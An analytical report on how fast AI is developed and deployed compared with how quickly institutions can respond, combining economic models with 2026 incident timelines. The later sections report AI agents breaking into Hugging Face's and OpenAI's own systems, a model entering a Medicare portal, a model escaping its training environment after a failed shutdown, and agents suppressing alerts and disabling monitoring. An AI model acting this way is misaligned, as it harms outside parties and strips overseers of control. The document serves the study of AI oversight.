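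Competing developers also lose some of the benefit of better safety research by speeding up, much as Peltzman thought drivers did with safer cars. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the pace stayed the same, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. With the firms speeding up, it would fall only to 66 per cent.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that if rival countries agreed to pause development, the time available to react to cheating would shrink. The model assumes that countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would advance faster than it could have at the start. A follower that initially needed 12 months to catch up would need only 5.7 after two years. In the main example, each country is willing to pay for enough monitoring only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months,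 so the agreement holds for about 19 months. Counts of chips in each country would show how quickly the catch-up time was shrinking.

### A safety threshold that moves at its own speed

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, danger depends on how far the leading firm has got ahead of safety. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum). A is the capability of the leader. X is a safety threshold, the capability that alignment research or institutions can cope with, and it advances at a constant speed g that is less than 1. If the leader moves at speed *a*, the distance D = A − X changes at the rate

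dD/dt = a − g

This is the simplest form of a speed-steering gap. The hazard is zero when D is zero or negative. It may jump as soon as D exceeds zero, and it then stays level or rises as D grows.

Suppose, for illustration, that g = 0.5 and the hazard is 0.01 × D a month. A leader that starts level with the threshold and races for 12 months ends up 6 units ahead of it, with a cumulative hazard of 0.36, or a 30 per cent chance of disaster. After 24 months, the cumulative hazard is 1.44, four times as high, and the chance of disaster is 76 per cent. If the leader stops after 12 months, the threshold takes another 12 months to catch up, which adds a further 0.36 to the cumulative hazard. A leader that moves at speed 0.5 throughout stays level with the threshold and faces no hazard.

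Speed matters more here than it does for Gan's step hazard. This again results from an assumption about time, that the threshold advances at the same rate whatever the firms do.

Fudenberg and Koh use the model to ask whether firms that care only about profit would hold back voluntarily. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead of the threshold. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe speed g, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is smaller than this increase, both firms race, because the extra growth is worth more than avoiding the danger.

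A firm that holds back while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α. When λ exceeds this loss, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone). When λ is between the two values, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are as follows.

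| Speed of the safety threshold | Permanent restraint fails if λ is below | Perpetual racing fails if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Firms are thus most likely to race when the danger is low, and faster safety progress makes restraint easier because they give up less growth. But a leader already far ahead of the threshold keeps racing, since waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth.

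Secrecy makes restraint even harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only after a lag of L months, the firm can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of L × (1 − g). When neither racing nor restraint clearly dominates, firms remain restrained only if the lag is short enough. In this case, faster detection, which is one part of steering capacity, directly reduces the speed that firms choose.

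These results depend on the assumption that the threshold moves at a fixed speed. If safety researchers need the newest systems to make progress, a slower leader would also slow the threshold, and holding back would achieve less. Testing this would require measuring capability and safety on the same scale. For example, evaluators could record each year the hardest tasks that AI systems complete and the hardest tasks on which inspectors can reliably detect misbehaviour. They could then see whether the second measure kept rising in years when the first slowed.

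### Speed limits that change as people learn

All these models assume that somebody knows how dangerous the technology is. Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo drop that assumption in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, the technology is either good or bad, and people find out which by using it more or by waiting. A firm decides at each date how far to scale it up, and cannot scale it down again. A regulator can tax the firm, subsidise it or forbid it from scaling up further.

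The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks than society is. This may be because it keeps an unusually large share of the gains, for instance, or bears only part of the losses.

An *adaptive speed limit* is a ceiling on the scale of the technology at each date. The firm pays nothing to operate below the ceiling but may not exceed it. Over time, the regulator uses what it has learned to decide whether to raise the ceiling and by how much.

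According to the first theorem, the best ceiling is the path that the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. No other policy gives a better result in the worst case, taken over every way the firm might learn and every attitude to risk that the model allows.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose that society gains 10 and the firm 20 from scaling up a good technology, while society loses 100 and the firm 20 from scaling up a bad one. Society should go ahead only if the chance that the technology is good exceeds 91 per cent, but the firm will go ahead above 50 per cent. The regulator puts the chance at 95 per cent and permits expansion. If the firm privately knows of a fault and puts the chance at 40 per cent, it will hold back. Society would want that too, because any chance too low for the firm is also too low for society.

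The theorem guarantees only that society does at least as well on average as it would with the regulator in direct control. If the firm puts the chance at 70 per cent, it will still expand even though society would lose on average, and the ceiling will not prevent it.

The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers the best guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace. Other policies can offer the same guarantee, but they involve payments that the regulator would later have reason to change, and a firm that expected such changes could alter its behaviour to influence them.

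Neither theorem determines how fast a technology should advance. If the regulator is optimistic, the limit may be too high to restrain anyone, and if the regulator learns something alarming, the limit may stop rising. *Technology Speed Limits* extends the results to cases where people can also use the time to repair a bad technology, but repairs become harder as its scale grows. This growing difficulty is close to Collingridge's dilemma and gives a further reason to go slowly.

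The results depend on firms being more willing than society to take risks. If firms were more cautious than society, perhaps because they feared lawsuits, a ceiling would not speed them up. Researchers could check whether products that firms voluntarily held back later proved more dangerous than those they released at once.

Medical records could help separate learning by use from learning by waiting, because some drugs reach millions of patients within a year and others take a decade. Faster use brings knowledge sooner if doctors discover side effects after a certain number of patients have taken a drug, but it only exposes more people in the meantime if they discover them after a certain number of years.

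### Two models of institutional lag

*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) models Ogburn's cultural lag as two S-shaped curves, one for the spread of a technology and one for the coverage of the rules that govern it. The "social burden" is the area between the curves while the technology is ahead. If the rules start to apply after L years and then take D years to go from 10 to 90 per cent coverage, they reach half coverage after L + D/2 years.

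Kim sets L at 1.67 years, the time between the launch of ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act coming into force. D, the length of the rollout, is set at 2 years, based on the Act's original timetable. Starting a year earlier cuts the burden by 64.2 per cent, while halving the rollout to one year cuts it by 30.3 per cent. Kim concludes that timely action matters more than efficient enforcement.

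This result follows almost entirely from the midpoint formula. The area between two such curves is roughly the distance between their midpoints. The technology reaches its midpoint after 1 year and the rules reach theirs after 2.67, a distance of 1.67 years. Cutting L by a year brings the rules' midpoint forward by a year and removes about 60 per cent of that distance, while cutting D by a year brings it forward by half a year and removes about 30 per cent. Kim acknowledges the formula's role and describes the figures as illustrations of a structural trend.

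The inputs also don't directly measure deployment or steering. The technology curve is based on the doubling time of the computing power used to train AI, not on the number of users, and a rule counts as coverage whether or not it works. Kim asks for tests against historical data, such as the spread of the internet. These tests would show whether the harm followed the area between the curves. Seat belts would be another candidate, because the dates of the American belt laws are known.

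Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, studies jobs and not accidents, but it isolates the effect of speed more cleanly, because the fast and slow paths end with the same amount of automation. AI eventually takes over 35 per cent of work tasks. The workers it displaces need retraining, and the number who complete it each year is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

U is the number of workers in the queue, Z is the most workers the system can retrain in a year, and ρ is the rate at which workers would finish if there were no queue. When the queue is short, M is close to ρU, so each worker finishes as quickly as possible. When the queue is long, M approaches Z, and every additional worker makes the others wait longer.

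Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast path. Job losses peak at 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year on the slow path and 8.75 per cent on the fast one. The system can retrain at most 2.6 per cent a year in both cases. As the wait for retraining lengthens and wages in the remaining jobs come under pressure, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 per cent.

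The result depends on the assumption that retraining capacity stays fixed, and the level of that capacity is also assumed. Levy Yeyati fitted the model to an American survey of displaced workers, which is the source of the 8 per cent figure. If capacity grows by 5 per cent a year, the productivity gain needed to justify the fast path falls slightly, from 7.2 to 6.5 per cent. Researchers could test the mechanism by comparing towns where factories closed all at once with towns where they closed gradually, using pre-closure counts of training places.

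The same arithmetic would apply to accidents wherever a fixed number of investigators or safety engineers handles a growing number of fault reports. Doubling the rate of reports could then more than double the backlog, even if each fault was no harder to fix.

In this model, speed does the most harm when capacity is low but not extremely low. The productivity gain needed to justify the fast path rises from 3.4 per cent at twice the reference capacity to 7.2 per cent at the reference level and 9.0 per cent at half of it, then falls to 7.6 per cent at a sixth. When capacity is very scarce, many workers give up even under the slow path, so the fast path adds less harm. If accidents follow the same pattern, a statistical test for a steady decline in the effect of speed as steering improves could miss a real interaction, especially in a sample with many very weak institutions.

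## Deployment speed and steering capacity in AI, as measured in 2025 and 2026

AI companies, evaluators and governments now publish some figures on how fast AI is developing and spreading and how quickly people respond when it goes wrong, though rarely in units that can be compared. "Speed" can mean how fast models become more capable, how often developers release new ones, or how fast use grows among people and firms. Only growth in use is deployment speed in the strict sense. Growth in capability can change how dangerous each hour of use is, and the rate of releases determines how much work there is for anyone who has to check the new models.

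### Capability, releases and use

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In January, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate of the doubling time in October 2026 was about 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158. At 129 days, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, with a range of about elevenfold to fivefold across the interval.

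Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that Google model a score of 53 on 30 September, 23 points above Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash range. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Carbon a score of 59, nine points above Argon. This implies that Argon's score had dropped from 53 to about 50, probably because the company had revised the index. Index points are therefore useful for ranking models at one time but are a poor measure of growth.

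A company can release models often without making them much more capable. Google shipped four Flash models in 106 days while its more powerful Gemini 3.5 Pro, promised for June, did not appear. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google's best model then ranked tenth on the index. By contrast, Argon brought a large gain in the autumn, after more than seven months without a new model above the Flash range. Gemini 4 Neon then came out three weeks after Carbon and scored one point higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

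The growth rate of AI use depends heavily on what one counts. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. Google's customers sent or received 7 billion tokens (pieces of text) a minute through its programming interface in the third quarter of 2025. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* puts the figure at 22 billion by mid-2026. Surveys show slower growth. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7 per cent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 9 per cent did in mid-2025. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 23 per cent in February 2024 to 34 per cent around the end of February 2025.

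| Measure | Type of speed | Time to double at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Capability | 4 months |
| Tokens through Google's interface | Use | 5 to 6 months |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | Use | 8 months |
| Share of American firms using AI | Use | 16 months |
| Share of American adults who have tried ChatGPT | Use | 22 months |

The figures cover different periods, and a share of firms or adults cannot keep doubling. Even so, credible figures can support calling AI's deployment either fast or slow. Token counts are the closest equivalent to kilometres driven, because they rise when the same people use AI more. They also rise when models produce more tokens for the same work. On the index's tasks, Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 27,000, for the same score, so moving the same work from Astra to Argon would more than double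 the measured use.

### Evaluators and regulators

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of limited capacity, METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all. Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measured time horizon, and finds none for any newer frontier model as of October 2026. If time horizons have kept doubling every 129 days, a figure that old shows only half of current capability.

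An evaluator with the same staff and tests can also lose steering capacity just because the models improve. METR wrote in January that its latest test set has relatively few tasks that the newest models cannot do. Reviewers found that at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, so somebody has to read the results as well as run the tests.

Some independent evaluators have gained better access to AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies can remove some confidential information from what the assessors publish, and OpenAI can also ask for delays. Assessors inside a company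 may notice a problem months before outsiders would, but they cannot order the company to stop anything, so their presence is more likely to speed up detection than correction.

Governments have more power but use it more slowly. The European Commission's AI Office said in 2025 that it employed more than 125 people. Most of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2026, but in July 2026 the Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. The office's size did not change when the rules were postponed, so a staff count would not reflect the longer response time.

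*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days. An index of formal powers would have wrongly rated this government as weak, and would have made the opposite mistake about the Federal Reserve before 2008.

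### Four models in seven weeks

Google's autumn releases provide a worked example of the ratio. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, lists them as Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Neon came out on 18 November, 49 days after Argon. Suppose the American government had examined each model for the full 30 days before its release.

The average number of models under review equals the length of a review divided by the average gap between releases. Google's four releases over 49 days had three gaps averaging 16.3 days. With 30-day reviews, the government would therefore have an average of about 1.8 Google models under review at once (30 ÷ 16.3). If five developers all released models at that pace, it would have about nine.

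At some point, reviewers would have had three models to examine at once, more than the average. The reviews of Argon and Carbon would have overlapped on 28–30 September, and those of Carbon and Neon on 19–28 October. Whenever Hydrogen came out within the seven weeks, its 30-day review would have coincided with part of one of those overlaps.

Dividing by a different period gives a different answer, even though the review still takes 30 days.

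| Time available | Days | 30 days divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between Gemini 4 releases | 16 | 1.8 |
| From Carbon's release to Neon's | 21 | 1.4 |
| Average gap between the earlier Flash releases | 35 | 0.85 |
| From Argon's release to Neon's replacing it | 49 | 0.61 |
| Doubling of METR's time horizon | 129 | 0.23 |
| Gap before Argon | over 210 | under 0.14 |

Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app, so 49 days can represent the working life of a model. A review seems fast enough compared with that period, but by the first measure it seems to take nearly twice as long as it should.

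The ratio of 1.8 measures workload, and a second team of reviewers would handle the excess. Because these reviews come before release, the ratio does not imply that any model is released unchecked. If reviewers started on release day instead, their findings could come too late. They would have finished reviewing Carbon nine days after Neon had overtaken it. The delay matters less when measured against METR's trend, since capability would grow by about 17 per cent during a 30-day review.

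"Release" can mean the first customer's access or the general public's. Google first gave Argon and Carbon only to selected users, so a review due before public access would have had more time than one due before the first customer got the model. Reviewers might also reasonably spend less time on Neon than on Argon, although a one-point gain on an index doesn't guarantee that a model's dangerous behaviour has changed equally little.

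### Measuring governance lag

Liu, who directs research on embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) at an institute in Shenzhen, proposes a more systematic way to measure institutional response. Liu defines governance lag as the delay and mismatch in capability between a measurable change in deployment and a response that can deal with its consequences. Governance lag has three parts.

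| Lag | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Deployment or its effects change | Institutions can reliably see the change |
| Institutional | Somebody verifies the signal | Institutions begin a substantive response |
| Distributive | Wages, hours or regional employment suffer | Support reaches the people affected |

The most useful part of the proposal is its definition of a "substantive" response as one that changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded support scheme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This definition is looser than requiring that a response fix the problem, since a formal review may achieve nothing, but it lets researchers date a response without waiting years to see whether it worked.

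Liu also asks for the share of deployments that reporting covers, because an institution can respond quickly to every report it receives even when those reports cover few deployments. Liu suggests, for example, a review when robots' operating hours in a group of warehouses rise by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10 per cent. Liu says that these thresholds are illustrative and that nobody has validated them. Data on robots that run on general AI models are still scarce, so the indicators have had no real test in the field Liu designed them for.

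They can be applied to an AI incident in Australia. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The dates come from Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on newspaper reports and OpenAI's account.

| Step | Date | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
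| The model enters the portal | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI discovers this | mid-August | about 58 |
| OpenAI e-mails the agency responsible | 10 September | 84 |
| The agency reads the e-mail | 11 September | 85 |
| The agency tells Australia's cyber-security authority | 15 September | 89 |
| The agency asks OpenAI for details | 22 September | 96 |

Australia's prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

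The Australian government did not know about the incident for 84 of the 96 days, and this was its observational lag. The longest single delay was the first 58 days or so, when OpenAI did not know either. A reporting law would not have shortened that delay. California, for example, has since January 2026 required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. OpenAI took about 26 days after discovery to report this incident, though it may not have met California's definition.

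OpenAI found the access only because a more serious incident in July led it to review earlier activity. Average response times are likely to be too low, because they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being instructed to. This is among the best-documented AI accidents so far, so most of the response can be dated. The dates in the table come from *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) and *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

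| Date | Event | Days since the June alert |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices early signs of trouble | about −30 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, and staff let the test continue | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in without knowing who was behind it | 19 |
| 19 July | OpenAI's agents break into some of OpenAI's own systems | 22 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models broke into Hugging Face | 24 |
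| 18 August | OpenAI describes its pauses in training | 52 |
| About 24 August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | 58 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 60 |
| 30 September | California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | 95 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 142 |

The break-in lasted about two and a half days, according to California's complaint. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that straight afterwards the company paused the use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

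The response took roughly 24 days, measured from the June alert to the first pause, which came at about the time of OpenAI's announcement. The time available was less than 19 days, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in by then. The ratio of response time to available time is therefore at least 1.3. It would have been close to zero if the staff on call had stopped the test on 27 June. As at Knight Capital, where nobody acted on 97 e-mails, the delay came from how people treated a warning that had arrived in time.

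OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general goes further and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This is hard to judge in hindsight without knowing how many false alarms OpenAI's tools sent. If they sent hundreds of similar alerts that month, the one on 27 June may not have stood out.

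It is also unclear when the response time should end. On 20 September another OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this as the second halt in three months. If both incidents are the same harm, models escaping their test environments, then the summer's corrections had not fully worked and the response was still incomplete after 85 days. If only break-ins at other companies count, the response ended in July.

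The state governments' response looks different on Liu's indicators. Counting from 21 July, taken as the date when OpenAI verified the signal, Alabama opened a formal investigation within about 34 days. California issued a subpoena after 71 days and sued after 118. The lawsuit seeks court orders and penalties, but it did not by itself change any enforceable obligation. OpenAI's spokesperson objected that it singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have indeed disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests.

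None of the usual measures of speed would have shown that this accident was coming. The model mainly responsible was for internal use only, so the number of releases and the number of ChatGPT users had no bearing on it. The relevant exposure was the time agents spent running inside OpenAI's own tests, a figure the company does not publish.

### From an alert to a halt

OpenAI now has a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Knight Capital, which took 45 minutes to stop its faulty orders, had no comparable system. However, the 35 seconds exclude any time between the first sign of harm and the decision to intervene.

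Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full time, the halt accounts for about 1 per cent of the time between detecting the activity and stopping the work.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in the incident of 20 September, the alert came within 15 minutes and somebody acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, about 168 minutes in all, until a person stopped it. A reliable 35-second halt would have cut most of that time if the person who acknowledged the alert had decided to use it. A faster switch would have made no difference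 after the June alert, when staff looked at the evidence and chose to continue.

Automatic monitoring can grow with use more easily than a staff of inspectors can. OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity itself. If the company runs twice as many agents, it can run twice as much monitoring. Adding people to answer the alerts is harder, and if their number stayed fixed, alerts would queue up in the same way as workers waiting for retraining in Levy Yeyati's model.

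Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lending booms seem to weaken bank supervision through politics and complacency, but AI agents could weaken their own supervision directly. A measurement of steering capacity taken with last year's models may therefore not hold for this year's.

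### Incident counts without exposure

Stanford University's AI Index, which uses a public database of reported incidents, counts 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. These figures do not show how the accident rate changed, because there is no agreed measure of exposure to AI.

| If use grew by | Incidents per unit of use changed by |
|---|---|
| 20% | +29% |
| 55% | about 0% |
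| 100% | −22% |
| 200% | −48% |

All these growth rates are plausible for 2025, depending on whether one counts firms, people or tokens. The same 362 incidents can therefore mean that using AI became much more dangerous or about half as dangerous. American road deaths raised the same problem, but estimates of the miles driven were available.

A single denominator would not be enough either, because the database includes fake videos, faulty chatbots and self-driving car crashes. Kilometres driven would suit the cars, and conversations might suit the chatbots. For agents, the best unit may be hours spent running with access to outside systems, since an agent that works all night has more opportunity to do damage than one that answers a question.

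The numerator, the number of recorded incidents, is just as uncertain. Incidents enter the database mainly when journalists or other members of the public report them, so more press attention can raise the count. If the share of incidents reported rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the count would rise by half with no change in the number of accidents.

California's complaint suggests how many incidents may be missing. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public, at most a third. If so, those 80 or more incidents would equal over a fifth of the worldwide total for 2025, though many may have been too minor to qualify for the database.

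Incident counts treat minor and serious incidents alike. The Hugging Face break-in involved about 700 agents and could count as one incident or several, since the agents also got into other companies' systems. Aviation statistics define fatal accidents and hull losses separately and divide each by the number of flights. AI developers could do something similar. Control Room tracks every research job in which OpenAI runs a model, so the company probably already has the figures needed to calculate incidents per million agent-hours.

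## Whether the measure can guide decisions about AI

The first argument for using the measure on AI is that rules may arrive too slowly. American mortgage rules and seat-belt laws took years to arrive, while the length of the tasks AI models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. Some of the harms people fear from AI, such as a permanent loss of human control, would also leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

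AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* sets out a four-step argument. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) AI may make technology and society change very quickly. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, so faster change gives them less control. Events could move so fast that people have almost no part in directing them. A future that people do not direct would probably be bad for them. AI Impacts compares the problem to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car travels before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to press them.

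*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a rough figure for the time available. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The table divides some past response times by that interval.

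| Correction | Response time | Divided by 12 months | Divided by 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause after the June alert | 24 days | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Grounding of the 737 MAX after its first crash | 135 days | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Replacement of the A330's airspeed probes | 220 days | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| American mortgage rules | 45 months | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| First state law on wearing seat belts, after the federal rule to fit them | 17 years | 17 | 34 |

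New laws would come years too late, aviation regulators would be close to the limit, and a company that controls its own models would have time to spare. Past corrections did not all take years, although OpenAI's pause may not count as one, since another of its models escaped two months later. A company can switch off a model on its own computers in less than a minute, but it cannot recall a model once anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make it work. Amodei's interval also reflects a fear rather than a measurement.

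### What carries over from cars, aircraft and banks

Of the three records, only the one on bank lending linked fast growth to more accidents. AI resembles lending in that additional use may be riskier than existing use. As people use AI more, they give it tasks that nobody has tested it on, and each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

AI failures could also spread as bank failures do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that if essential institutions depend on the same models, many of them could fail together. But this concentration also helps with correction, because a developer that repairs a model on its own servers repairs it for every customer at once. Airlines, by contrast, had to replace the A330's probes one aircraft at a time.

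There is less historical evidence that good steering matters most when deployment is fast, because even the study of liberalisation in 53 countries did not test the pace of reform. Anyone who applies the ratio to AI is assuming that speed makes steering more important.

The records are no guide to harms that people cannot undo. Investigators were there to study every air crash, and governments were there to write new rules after 2008. People can learn from a serious accident only if they survive it with their ability to respond intact. A long record of recoveries is also weak evidence that people will recover from the next disaster, because nobody would be left to record one that killed everyone.

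Whether AI could cause such a disaster is a separate question. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that severe disruption is far from extinction, because people are spread across the world and many could adapt. Each step from a local failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence, and a high deployment speed is not that evidence.

Smaller accidents can give warning, but only if enough time passes before a larger one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, worries that capabilities could advance so quickly that evidence from such "warning shots" has little time to influence research and decisions.

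### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to have much more time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and people's adoption of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They argue that adoption is especially slow where mistakes could be dangerous.

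Some products have to fail in real conditions before developers can improve them. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan largely agrees that this is true of self-driving cars and travel-booking agents. Developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

Adoption figures support both sides, since the number of ChatGPT users has grown much faster than the share of American firms using AI. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins of mid-2026 matter more for accidents, because they involved research models that no customer had adopted. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Caution about using AI in hospitals and power stations does not limit exposure inside AI companies.

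Slow adoption can also result from steering. If hospitals adopt AI slowly because a regulator demands evidence, a government that responds by weakening the regulator would remove the steering that caused the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. Shorter response times would be useful whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of AI.

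### Luck, steering and faster detection

AI Impacts lists several objections to the argument from speed, including that deliberate steering may have little to do with whether civilisations survive. The cluster of national peaks in road deaths gives this objection some support, since no shared policy explains it. The evidence for steering is better on a smaller scale. For example, strict bank supervisors closed failing banks sooner. There is no record to show whether steering can prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

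AI Impacts also objects that the same argument would justify worry about many technologies and cannot be used to tell which ones are dangerous. This is correct, since mobile phones spread rapidly and apparently did no harm. The measure therefore has to be combined with a separate estimate of how dangerous the technology is.

A third objection is that AI will not only create risks faster but also help people detect and respond to them faster. Automatic monitoring of AI agents already does some of this. The gain depends on which part of the response AI speeds up. Suppose, for illustration, that detecting a fault, deciding what to do and repairing it each take people 10 days. If AI makes detection and repair ten times as fast but people still take 10 days to decide, the response time falls from 30 days to 12. If AI also cuts the time available to a quarter, the ratio of response time to time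 available rises by 60 per cent (0.4 × 4 = 1.6). At OpenAI in June, the monitoring tool raised the alert, and people decided to let the test continue.

### Who bears the harm

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that when a technology's accidents mainly hurt its users, the harm is limited because people can stop using it. People would stop flying if the danger outweighed the benefits, so if they keep flying, they are better off on average despite the occasional crash. An unsafe technology can make the world much worse only if its accidents mainly hurt other people, as the escape of a virus from a laboratory would.

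Users can limit a risky technology by refusing to use it only if they know the risk, and few passengers on the 737 MAX did. Refusal also applies to only some AI accidents, because the people harmed are not always users. A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can stop using it, but Hugging Face had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's test.

Garfinkel does not expect accidents that hurt outsiders to continue indefinitely. The more unsafe a technology is, the less reason people have to develop or use it, and engineers can usually make it safer, unless an early disaster leaves them no chance to do so. Competition can outweigh these incentives. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air to be ready to strike, accepting a higher risk of accidents. One crashed in Greenland in 1968, although Denmark, which governed the island, had declared its territory free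 of nuclear weapons.

This is a further reason to count the hours in which agents can reach other people's systems separately from conversations with willing users.

### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that if democratic countries stop, authoritarian governments will build the technology first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives these among its reasons for rejecting a halt as infeasible and undesirable, and calls for a slower pace instead.

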